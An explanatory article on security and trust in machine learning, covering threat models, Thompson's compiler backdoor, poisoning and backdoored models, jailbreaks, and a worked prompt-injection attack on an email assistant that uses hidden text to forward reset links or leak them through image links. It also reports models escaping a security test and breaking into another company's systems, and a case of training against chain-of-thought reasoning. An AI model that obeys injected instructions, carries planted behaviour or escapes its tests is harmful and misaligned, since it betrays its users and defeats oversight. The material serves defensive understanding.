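# Computer security and trust in machine learning: what users must assume about how a model was trained and updated

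## What do "threat model" and "trust" mean in computer security?

Computer security is the study of how to keep computer systems working as intended when somebody wants them to fail. Like reliability engineers, security engineers plan for worn-out disks and careless typing, but they must also plan for an opponent who studies the system and chooses when and where to attack. Machine learning, in which a developer produces a program by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules, has given the field a new kind of system to protect and users a new kind of supplier to depend on. Most people and organisations that rely on a language model did not train it and cannot read its workings as a programmer reads code, and many never have a copy of it. They largely rely on the developer's word about how it was trained and what the latest update changed. Computer security had terms for this kind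 of dependence long before machine learning became common.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what somebody wants to protect and from whom. It has four parts: the asset (the thing of value), the adversary's goal, what the adversary knows, and what the adversary can do. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a chapter of an open textbook, uses "adversary" for anyone who breaks into a system on purpose, including testers hired by the owner.

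In a threat model for a banking app on a phone, the assets are the money in the account and the transaction history. One possible adversary is a thief who is on the same café network as the customer and wants to send a payment in the customer's name. The thief knows how the app works, since anyone can download a copy and take it apart, but does not know the customer's password. He can read and alter whatever crosses the network, but he cannot unlock the phone. Encrypting the traffic between phone and bank is a good defence against him. If the adversary is instead a bank employee with permission to move money between accounts, the assets and the goal are the same, but the encryption is useless because the employee works at the end where the bank decrypts the messages. This is called the insider threat. According to LibreTexts, it is hard to defend against because the insider's actions look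 legitimate.

The question "is this app secure?" can't be answered without specifying the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make the same point to machine learning researchers who propose defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could defeat any defence by rewriting the model.

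When specifying what an adversary knows, designers should by strong convention assume that the adversary understands how the system works, and should keep secret only small things such as passwords and keys. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work of 1883, and Saltzer and Schroeder included open design among their principles for secure systems in 1975. Carlini and colleagues add that anything a defender does want to hide must be easy to replace after a leak, and that nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. A password can meet both requirements, but the general design of a widely used product fails the first because its maker cannot replace it quickly.

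### Why the worst case counts

Most engineering goals are positive, which makes them easy to test. A designer can check whether Alice can read a file by asking her to open it, and she will complain if she can't. Security goals are mostly negative. LibreTexts gives the example "Lucifer cannot read the file". To meet that goal, the designer must find and block every route to the file, while Lucifer needs only one that the designer missed and has no reason to report it. A single working attack proves a system insecure, but even after a hundred attacks fail, the next might succeed.

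Random testing is poor at finding rare failures that an adversary could exploit. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion, and a tester tries a million inputs at random. The chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues use this case to show that random trials can hardly distinguish such a system from one that never fails. That failure rate may be good enough for a reliability engineer. But an adversary who knows the failing input, perhaps because he put the failure there, can trigger it whenever he likes, so the average rate has no bearing on the damage. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to use adaptive adversaries, who know the defence and tailor their attacks to it. A defence may stop older attacks only because nobody designed them to defeat it.

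*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) repeats the computer scientist Butler Lampson's observation that no real-world system, not even a house, is perfectly secure, and that defenders instead raise the cost of an attack until protection and recovery are in sensible balance. The worst case is therefore defined within a threat model, and choosing a threat model is partly a judgement about which adversaries are worth the expense of defending against.

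### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a party or component is trusted if its failure would break the user's security, whether or not it deserves to be relied on. Calling it trusted is therefore not a compliment, as it would be in everyday speech. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence for relying on it. The bank employee in the example is trusted because the bank has given him the power to move money. If he is secretly robbing customers, he is still trusted but not trustworthy. The programmer and security researcher David A. Wheeler makes a similar distinction in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, where he advises anyone who must use a trusted component to choose a trustworthy one.

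A trust assumption is a claim that the user has not checked but that must be true for the user to be safe, such as "the bank vets its staff." The trusted computing base is everything these claims are about, which includes all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a security policy to hold. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, lists hardware, firmware and software but not people. A user's list has to include people, because anyone who can change the software can undo what it enforces.

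For the banking app, the base includes the phone's processor and operating system, the encryption code, the bank's servers and some of its staff. A game on the same phone is outside it, provided that the operating system keeps the two programs apart. The usual advice is to make the base as small as possible, since nobody can examine a very large one properly. Deciding which modules belong in it is harder. LibreTexts acknowledges that there is no simple procedure for this and that designers easily get it wrong. The easiest parts to overlook are tools that did their work long before the user started using the system.

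### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is such a tool. It translates the human-readable source code that programmers write into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Reviewers normally read the source and assume that the executable matches it. Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, challenged that assumption in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which builds an attack in three stages.

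He began with the old student puzzle of writing a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. This is possible, and the program can include any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

The second stage depends on the C compiler being written in C, so that each version compiles the source of the next. Thompson wanted to add a new symbol, "\v", for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejected any source that used the symbol, so he first wrote the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiled that. The new executable could handle "\v", so he could then replace the 11 in the source with "\v" and compile again. The source no longer contained the number 11, which survived only because each executable compiled it into the next.

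In the third stage, Thompson changed the compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and insert a backdoor while translating it, so that the resulting program accepted both the user's real password and one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one. When the compiler translated its own source, it now used the self-copying trick to put both insertions into the new compiler. He compiled this version once, installed the executable as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source. Anybody who then rebuilt the compiler from the clean source, using the installed compiler, got a compiler with both insertions, and anybody who rebuilt the login program got the backdoor.

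Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack would work at a lower level, in an assembler or the processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect. He credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier operating system, Multics. Wheeler names Paul Karger and Roger Schell as the first to discover the attack.

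Thompson did build the compromised compiler, though by Wheeler's account it never left his employer. Because of a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided, the compiler grew by one byte each time colleagues recompiled it. They played with this oddity until they broke the self-copying part, possibly without ever realising what they had found.

### Two replies

For about two decades, the attack was thought to have no defense. Wheeler then developed one, diverse double-compiling, from a suggestion by Henry Spencer, and published it in 2005 and more fully in 2009. In the simplest case, the checker starts with a suspect compiler executable, A, whose makers say they compiled it from its published source with an earlier copy of itself. The checker also uses a second, unrelated compiler, T.

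1. Compile the published source with T. The result, B, will not match A byte for byte, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A has no hidden code, then A and C were both built from the same source by a compiler that behaves as that source prescribes, so they should be bit-for-bit identical. If A carries a hidden insertion of Thompson's kind, C lacks it and the two differ. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, as most compilers do. T may be slow, and may even be malicious in other ways, as long as it does not tamper with this compilation. To escape detection, an attacker must therefore have corrupted both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

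Wheeler supports the method with a formal proof and with trials on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and one that he had deliberately corrupted. Other programmers have since applied the method to GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, and obtained identical results on three Linux distributions. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three checks used versions of the same compiler and shared many other components.

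A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a Microsoft development tool that was found in 2016 to be inserting reporting calls into the programs it compiled, which the method would not typically catch.

Reproducible builds, the other reply, apply to software in general. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the finished files. Several independent parties can then rebuild a program and compare results, and a copy that differs from the rest is suspect. The Reproducible Builds project describes the aim as an independently verifiable path from source to binary code. This method catches tampering with one company's build machines, but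 it does not by itself catch Thompson's attack, because rebuilders who all use the same corrupted compiler will all get the same corrupted program.

Two tools from cryptography make such comparisons practical. A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same huge file by comparing a few dozen characters.

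To create a digital signature for a file, the signer uses a private key to compute it from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A valid signature is evidence of a program's origin and integrity, but people often assume it proves more than that. The developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system that Wheeler cites, warn that properly signed code may still contain a backdoor if a developer was malicious or coerced, or if someone had broken into the developer's laptop. In the 2015 XcodeGhost case, attackers persuaded app makers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software. The security firm FireEye estimated that the counterfeit put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps, including WeChat, even though the makers and their source code were genuine.

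### How a developer makes and serves a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces an answer. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has many billions of them.

The developer first collects text from the web, books, program code and other sources, and filters it. In pretraining, an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts this text better. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further using smaller, more targeted datasets, such as example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, or tasks that a program can grade, so that the model acts as an assistant that follows instructions. The developer then tests the model for ability and harmful behaviour. To deploy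 the model, the developer loads the weights onto servers and adds other software, usually including standing instructions that the user does not see and filters on inputs and outputs. The developer may later replace the weights or change only the instructions and filters, and the product's name may stay the same in either case.

Training resembles compiling only in that it turns material people can at least partly read into an object they cannot read. A program's source specifies what the executable should do, but no document specifies what each weight should be. Two training runs on the same data also rarely produce identical bits, so reproducible builds do not carry over directly.

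Users of a hosted model send requests over a network and never receive the weights. Users of an open-weight model can download the weights, but usually not the training data. This leaves them roughly where Thompson's colleagues would have been with the executable and no source code. For a hosted model, the trusted computing base also includes the developer's machines. Papernot says that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, and gives the example of a processor that leaks the data passing through it.

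The last two terms, black-box and white-box access, describe how much an examiner or attacker can see. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes its weights and internal computation. Carlini and colleagues distinguish levels of black-box access by, among other things, how many queries someone may make and whether the answers include probabilities. They advise defenders to test against white-box attackers, because a defence that survives those will also survive black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

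Defenders also have a practical reason not to rely on keeping a model's weights secret. An insider may leak them, and someone who owns a device with the model on it may extract them. Even without the weights, Papernot explains, an attacker can send a black-box model carefully chosen queries, train a substitute on its answers and study the substitute. Attacks that work on the substitute often work on the original, because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

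## How does threat modelling apply to machine learning?

A threat model for a machine learning system has the same four parts as one for a banking app, but the defences that engineers normally base on it fit machine learning less well. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for keeping attackers out of shared computers. In 2018 Papernot examined how ten such principles apply to systems that learn from data. All of them have some counterpart in machine learning, but several of the counterparts are hard to apply because they require somebody to state what correct behaviour is.

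### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless somebody has granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Many machine learning models do the opposite and return an answer for any input. Papernot describes a medical insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of someone who is merely short-sighted, it still assigns them to one of the three.

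The operator can withhold any answer in which the model has low confidence, but the confidence score is itself a model output, and an attacker who can adjust the input can usually raise the score of a wrong answer. Papernot prefers to find the training examples that the model represents most like the new input and accept the answer only if their labels agree. For a model that keeps learning after release, the operator can train a candidate model on each new batch of data and discard both the candidate and the batch if performance on held-back test data shifts too much. The attacker then has to change the model in small steps, which takes longer but may still work.

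Some defences against adversarial examples break the rule of open design by keeping the model's gradient secret. An attacker can use the gradient to work out how each small change to an input would change the output. If it is hidden, the attacker can compute a gradient on a substitute model instead. In an experiment that Papernot cites, attacks computed on a substitute did more damage to the defended model than attacks computed on the defended model itself.

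The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless advises developers to minimise what an adversary knows. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) gives the example of a developer who fine-tunes a publicly known open model. An attacker can prepare attacks on the original model and expect many of them to work on the fine-tuned version. The advice is compatible with open design as long as secrecy only makes attacks harder and no defence relies on it. The analogy with cryptography fails in another respect, because a model's weights are both the mechanism and the secret, and replacing them after a leak means retraining the model.

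Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. In machine learning, this includes checking who may query the model and where its training data came from. A gatekeeping program can check a user's identity, although public services often do so weakly. Deciding whether a query is an attack is much harder, because the program has no description of legitimate queries to compare it with.

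Under least privilege, each program and person gets only the access needed for the job. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a server compute a prediction on encrypted data that only the user can decrypt. Papernot also suggests that a system could lose access to its training data after training. This achieves less than it would for an ordinary program, because the weights may retain pieces of the data that someone who queries the model may be able to extract.

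The work factor of a defence is the resources needed to get round it, which a designer compares with the resources the attacker has. A CAPTCHA that no model can solve offers little protection if attackers can hire people cheaply to solve it. Papernot adds that whoever commits first is at a disadvantage. A developer who watermarks a model trains it to give a telltale response to a secret input before any thief has a copy, and the thief can then alter the copy until the response disappears. An attacker who plants a backdoor also commits first, and the defender can then alter the model.

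In 2018 Papernot thought that this gave defenders an advantage against backdoors, because removing planted behaviour was often easier than planting it robustly. Later evidence from language models undermines that judgement. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite backdoors that survived later fine-tuning and even additional safety training. They also explain why work factors in this field are so uncertain. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for widely used learning algorithms, so estimates of the effort an attacker needs reflect only known attacks.

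Compromise recording is the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace an elaborate mechanism for preventing one. A model's operator can log queries and look for patterns. For example, a burst of queries that nearly match training examples suggests that someone is trying to find out whose data the developer used. But Papernot saw no clear way to distinguish the queries of an attacker copying a model from those of an ordinary customer.

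### The missing specification

Papernot's informal security policy for a learned model requires that the developer has implemented the model correctly, that the model does its task, and that it does only that task. The last requirement rules out backdoors, but nobody knows how to state it precisely enough to test.

One sentence can specify a program that sorts a list of names: the output must contain exactly the names in the input, in alphabetical order. A tester can check any output against that specification, and a mathematician can try to prove that the program satisfies it for every possible list. No such specification exists for a model that decides whether an email is fraudulent, which is a large part of why the developer used machine learning. The developer uses a finite set of training examples instead, but these don't settle what the model should do with a message unlike any of them.

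The set of valid inputs is hard to define. Anyone can define the set of all possible pixel grids, but almost all of them are noise, and nobody has a definition that picks out the natural images. It is also hard to measure how thoroughly a test has exercised the system. Testers of ordinary software count the lines of code that a test has run, but a neural network runs nearly all its lines on every input because what it has learned is in the weights. Researchers have tried counting the neurons that a test activates, but this can miss logic that depends on an arrangement of many neurons.

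Researchers therefore often settle for a narrower specification that they can write down. A common one for images requires that the model f give the same answer for an image x and for every altered image x′ that lies within a small distance ε of it:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Papernot calls this a toy policy and cites work by Jacobsen and colleagues on how a model that satisfies it too well can become insensitive to small changes that matter. An attacker can then alter what the picture shows without changing the model's answer.

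Privacy researchers have an advantage because differential privacy formally defines what a training algorithm may reveal about any one record. For security more generally, Papernot (2020), in *What Does It Mean for Machine Learning to Be Trustworthy?*, still listed a solid understanding of legitimate model behaviour among the things designers need. Legitimate behaviour is even harder to define for a general-purpose assistant, because its task is roughly to do whatever a user reasonably asks, which is vague even as an informal policy.

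### Average accuracy and the worst case

Without a specification, developers mostly report accuracy, the share of test examples that a model gets right. Accuracy predicts future performance if future inputs resemble the test examples. An adversary deliberately chooses inputs that differ from the test examples or that belong to the small share the model gets wrong.

Suppose an email filter classifies 99.9% of ordinary messages correctly, but a fraudster has found a phrasing that always gets past it. In one month the filter handles a million messages, including 50 from the fraudster. It misclassifies all 50 of these and about 1,000 of the others, so its overall accuracy is 99.895%. The monthly report rounds this to one decimal place, so it still shows 99.9% even though every attempt at fraud succeeded.

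For this reason Papernot pairs average-case performance with testing and worst-case performance with verification, or proof. Some proofs exist for narrow specifications. In randomized smoothing, which Vassilev and colleagues count among the more resilient defences, the operator runs a classifier on many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. The operator can then calculate a distance within which no alteration of the input can change that answer. The method usually reduces accuracy somewhat and certifies only some inputs. Its guarantee covers small numerical changes, so it helps little against a fraudster who rewrites an email from scratch.

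Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore improves the average case but not the worst case.

### Attacks by stage

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. As in computer security generally, an attacker may want to stop the system working (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or obtain secrets (privacy). For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants output that the developer has tried to block.

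Poisoning takes place during training. Developers of large models collect data from so many sources that no single organisation controls all of it. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. The publisher can defend against this by issuing a cryptographic hash of each file, so that anyone who downloads the data can detect a substitution. The hash does not help if the file was poisoned before the publisher computed its hash. Instead of poisoning data, an attacker can also offer other developers a pretrained model with a backdoor in its weights.

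Once the model is in use, an attacker can manipulate its inputs. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters got past a chatbot that refused to discuss it. Lack of inside knowledge is only a modest obstacle. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

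Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications built on language models join the developer's instructions and outside material, such as a web page, into a single text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the NCSC, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database their own command separately from whatever the user typed, but a language model has no separate channel for instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's warning that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection, so defenders should concentrate on limiting the damage.

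In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, often trying to get round the developer's restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, and the user is usually the victim.

An attacker can query a model to train a substitute on its answers or to recover parts of the original. One team recovered a layer of weights from commercial language models this way, although exact copying is impossible according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

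Training data can also leak. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than others, so an unusually low error on somebody's medical record suggests the record was in the training set. An attacker can sometimes give a language model the opening words of a training document and get the rest back, including names and telephone numbers.

ATLAS, a knowledge base maintained by the research organisation MITRE, covers much of the same ground through attackers' techniques and case studies. The NCSC points out that ATLAS mixes real-world observations with demonstrations by security teams and possibilities from academic research, so an entry does not mean that a criminal has used the technique. The NCSC's own principles cover a system from planning to retirement and assume that no defence will be complete. Designers should work out what happens to the rest of the system if the model fails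 and how they would notice a failure, because they can't count on the model to detect its own rising error rate.

### A threat model for an email assistant

An accountant might use a hosted assistant that reads her mailbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. Her assets are the contents of the mailbox (including any password-reset links), the power to send mail in her name, the accuracy of the summaries she acts on, and the availability of the service during working hours. At least three kinds of adversary belong in her threat model.

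| Adversary | Goal | Knowledge | Capabilities and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Get hold of private mail, or have mail sent in her name | How such assistants generally work, plus whatever he learns by experimenting on his own account | Can send her any message, including hidden text; cannot open her mailbox or change the model |
| Data poisoner | Make the model misbehave when it meets a chosen phrase | Which public websites developers are likely to collect | Can publish pages before training and email her the phrase afterwards; cannot edit the weights |
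| Insider at the developer | Read her mail, or alter the assistant without her knowledge | The weights, the standing instructions and the filters | Can change any of these, within whatever limits the developer enforces on its staff |

The outside sender has the easiest job because he needs only the accountant's email address. He writes a plausible question about an invoice and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to him. When the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application puts his hidden text into the same prompt as her request. If the model follows the instruction, the forwarding succeeds because she has authorised the assistant to send mail. He needs neither her password nor a flaw in the mail server. Vassilev and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker also instructs the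 model to send copies of the malicious email to all the user's contacts, so that it spreads like a worm.

The designer can set a precise goal against this adversary: nothing in an incoming message may cause mail to go to an address that the accountant has not approved. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce this by holding each outgoing message until she confirms the recipient. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls such a rule a prescript, a step that must come before access and gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. It also defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release them, which is close to what the accountant wants from her assistant.

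To confine the model, the designer has to block every route by which data could leave, not just email. For example, if her mail program displays images from the web, the attacker can use the hidden text to instruct the model to include an image link in its summary, with the reset code in the link's address. When the program requests the image, it sends the code to the attacker's server, and no email leaves her account. One approach that Vassilev and colleagues mention is to use several models with different permissions. A model that reads untrusted mail might have no access to tools, while another that can send mail never receives the raw messages.

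The accuracy of the summaries is harder to protect. If the hidden text causes the model to leave out a warning from the accountant's bank, no outside program can reliably detect the omission, because that would require a specification of a good summary. The accountant can be sure only by reading the mail herself. None of these defences stops the insider, who can change the software that applies them.

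### Testing against attackers who know the defence

The designer might add a filter that looks for instructions in incoming mail and catches all of 500 known attacks. The outside sender can still open his own account, test messages against the filter and rewrite them until one gets through. He might encode the instruction and ask the model to decode it, or put part of the instruction on a web page and have the email direct the model there. If the filter is itself a language model, it can also be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

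Defences against adversarial examples have often failed in this way. Vassilev and colleagues review work in which researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs, and a later team defeated 13 more defences with attacks tailored to them. Similarly, in 2024 Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used simple adaptive attacks to jailbreak leading safety-trained language models.

Vassilev and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try seriously to break it. They concede that this is difficult and slow, which helps explain why so many defences look strong when published but fail soon afterwards.

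### Do such attackers exist?

Some researchers doubt that these threat models describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues raised the objection in 2018, and Apruzzese and colleagues put it in the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Papernot had made a milder complaint about his own field. He argued that because researchers concentrated on image classifiers, where altering an input takes almost no resources, they defined attackers in terms of tiny changes to pixels and mostly stopped asking what resources an attack would require.

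According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect people's passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Fraudsters who attack face recognition are no more sophisticated. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Prosecutors say that a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. By contrast, several of the more sophisticated attacks in ATLAS are researchers' demonstrations that never led to attacks in the wild.

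The second part of the objection is that most of the harm from machine learning comes from ordinary error. If so, money spent defending against exotic attackers would do more good in routine testing. The literature on attacks can't settle this because it excludes ordinary inaccuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues do in their taxonomy.

The evidence on phishing shows that crude attacks are common, which is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Attackers did manipulate their inputs, and they used the easiest method that worked, as the work factor would lead us to expect. But the evidence doesn't show that refined attacks are rare, because the researchers looked at pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-optimised attack would aim to make the detector confidently wrong, so the sample would have missed it.

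Even if few white-box attackers exist, evaluators also assume one to find out how badly a system can fail, much as an engineer loads a bridge beyond the traffic it will carry. Prompt injection has made the dispute less important for language models, since the attacker in the accountant's case doesn't compute anything and only has to write a sentence in English.

The argument from ordinary error is the stronger half of the objection, and it should affect how designers spend their money. The NCSC tells them to plan for a sudden rise in the error rate, whether it comes from an attack, unfamiliar inputs or gradual change in the data. Many precautions help with all three. If the accountant has to confirm each new recipient, she will catch a message the assistant misaddressed as well as one a thief told it to send.

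## What does a user of a model take on trust?

In the accountant's threat model, the only adversary at the developer was a single insider. A user who wants to know everything she is relying on must also count the developer itself and all its suppliers among the parties who might fail her.

For example, a small medical clinic might receive several hundred letters a week from hospital specialists and pay for a hosted language model to summarize each one in a few lines. The summary gives the diagnosis, any change of medication and what the clinic must do next. The doctors open the full letter only if the summary looks odd. The clinic bought the service from a medical software company, which resells a large developer's model. The developer trained the model and runs it on a cloud company's servers.

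The clinic mainly needs to protect its patients' health and privacy. The patients never signed the contract, and many of them won't know a model has processed their letters. According to *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025), end users tend to be the most exposed to risk, although they are the least informed about it and the least able to control it.

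### Who could fail the clinic

The developer might lie about its training data, hide bad test results, or accept a drug company's money to make the summaries more positive about that company's products. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. These cases show that companies sometimes deceive the people who rely on them, but none involved a language model, so they don't show how often AI developers do this.

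An employee may act without the company's knowledge. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of its models. ByteDance called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post, but later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). He has repeatedly denied the accusation and blamed another intern, Yicai Global reports. Disrupted training is fairly easy to notice, so an insider who wanted to plant something in the model would let training finish normally.

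Data suppliers include the firms that sell examples to the developer and anyone who publishes a page that the developer collects. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne report that users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. The developer also depends on other people's software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traces 48 open-source projects used in AI systems and finds that they rely, directly or indirectly, on thousands of other packages, with 392 million lines of code in all.

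The cloud host may be able to copy or alter the letters, because it runs the machines on which the model processes them. The reseller can do the same, and can also change the model's standing instructions or quietly switch to a cheaper model. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, that one organisation may fill several of these roles. If the developer sold directly to the clinic from its own data centre, the clinic would have to trust fewer parties, but each would have more power.

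Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the outside attackers most likely to corrupt a leading model. They doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, because ransomware and data theft pay better. The clinic holds medical records, so by the same reasoning, a thief who never tampers with the model's weights is probably a more pressing danger to it than a foreign intelligence service.

The last party is the model itself, which may act outside its instructions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models did so in July 2026, when they escaped a security test and broke into another company's systems. A summariser that can only return text has far less scope for this than an assistant with access to the clinic's records and email.

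### Malice, negligence and honest error

A dangerous summary does a patient the same harm whether it results from a lie, carelessness or a mistake that a careful team could have made. But the clinic needs different evidence to guard against each cause.

If the developer has made an honest error, its records are good evidence, because nobody has falsified them and the developer also wants to find the fault. A negligent developer may have kept no records. The clinic then needs to know which checks the developer routinely makes, who is responsible for them and what better ones would cost. A malicious developer can forge its records and lie about its checks, so evidence against malice has to come from a source the developer does not control.

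One recent training failure lies somewhere between error and negligence. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers want to check this reasoning for signs of bad intent, so they want developers to hide it from the grader used in training. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the grader in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

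Redwood Research says it is speculating about what happened inside the company, but thinks someone could probably have caught the error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% of samples were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 without a fault would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed a separate, earlier error at least 99% of the time, because that error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. The small error therefore looks like bad luck, while the large one looks more like the result of a weak process, especially as it was at least the second of its kind. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case and seems to take more care over the parts it does rely on.

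No customer could have made that inspection. Outsiders know about the error because the developer disclosed it in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

### Nine assumptions

For the clinic to be safe, nine claims have to be true, and so far it has checked none of them.

1. The training data were as described. The developer says that it used licensed medical texts and public web pages and removed patient records. This is false if a supplier mislabelled what it sold, if a filter failed, or if the developer took data it had no right to. The people in the records suffer first, since the model may leak their details. The clinic's own patients suffer if the data left out letters like theirs, for example those from children's hospitals.

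2. Training followed the stated procedure. Suppose the developer says that doctors rated thousands of practice summaries and that it trained the model on their ratings. A bug, a saboteur or a manager who was short of money could make that untrue. If the raters were in fact laypeople who liked a smooth read, the model may have learned to drop the awkward qualifications that a doctor needs.

3. Nobody planted hidden behaviour. A poisoner, an insider or the developer could have trained the model to leave out side effects whenever a letter names a particular drug. Patients who take that drug are harmed, while everyone else gets good summaries and has no reason to complain. Banerjee and Aarne also describe "secret loyalties", where a model would work for an attacker in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. They consider current models not yet capable of this.

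4. Test results are complete and honest. The developer advertises that 98% of test summaries contained no serious omission. It may have run five tests and published the best, or trained the model on the test letters. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a demonstration that a model's owner can evade an accurate fairness audit by using a more interpretable stand-in for the model. The victims are buyers who chose this product over a better one with a more modest advertisement, and those buyers' patients.

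5. The model served is the model tested. The reseller may substitute a simpler model because it costs less to run, a possibility that Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise without giving a real case. An attacker who has broken in may replace the weights with a poisoned set, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. The clinic then pays for one model and gets another, and its doctors rely on test results that no longer apply.

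6. Updates preserve what was promised. During a month's trial, the clinic found that summaries always included drug doses. The developer later fine-tunes the model to write more briefly, and some of the doses disappear. Nobody intended any harm. Models can get worse at old tasks while learning new ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A clinic that tested thoroughly at the start is especially exposed if its good results persuaded the doctors to stop checking.

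7. The provider handles prompts as promised. The contract says that the provider keeps letters for 30 days and never trains on them. That promise fails if an engineer turns on a log and forgets it, if an employee looks up a neighbour, or if the reseller keeps copies for a product of its own. This can harm every patient, including those whose summaries are perfect.

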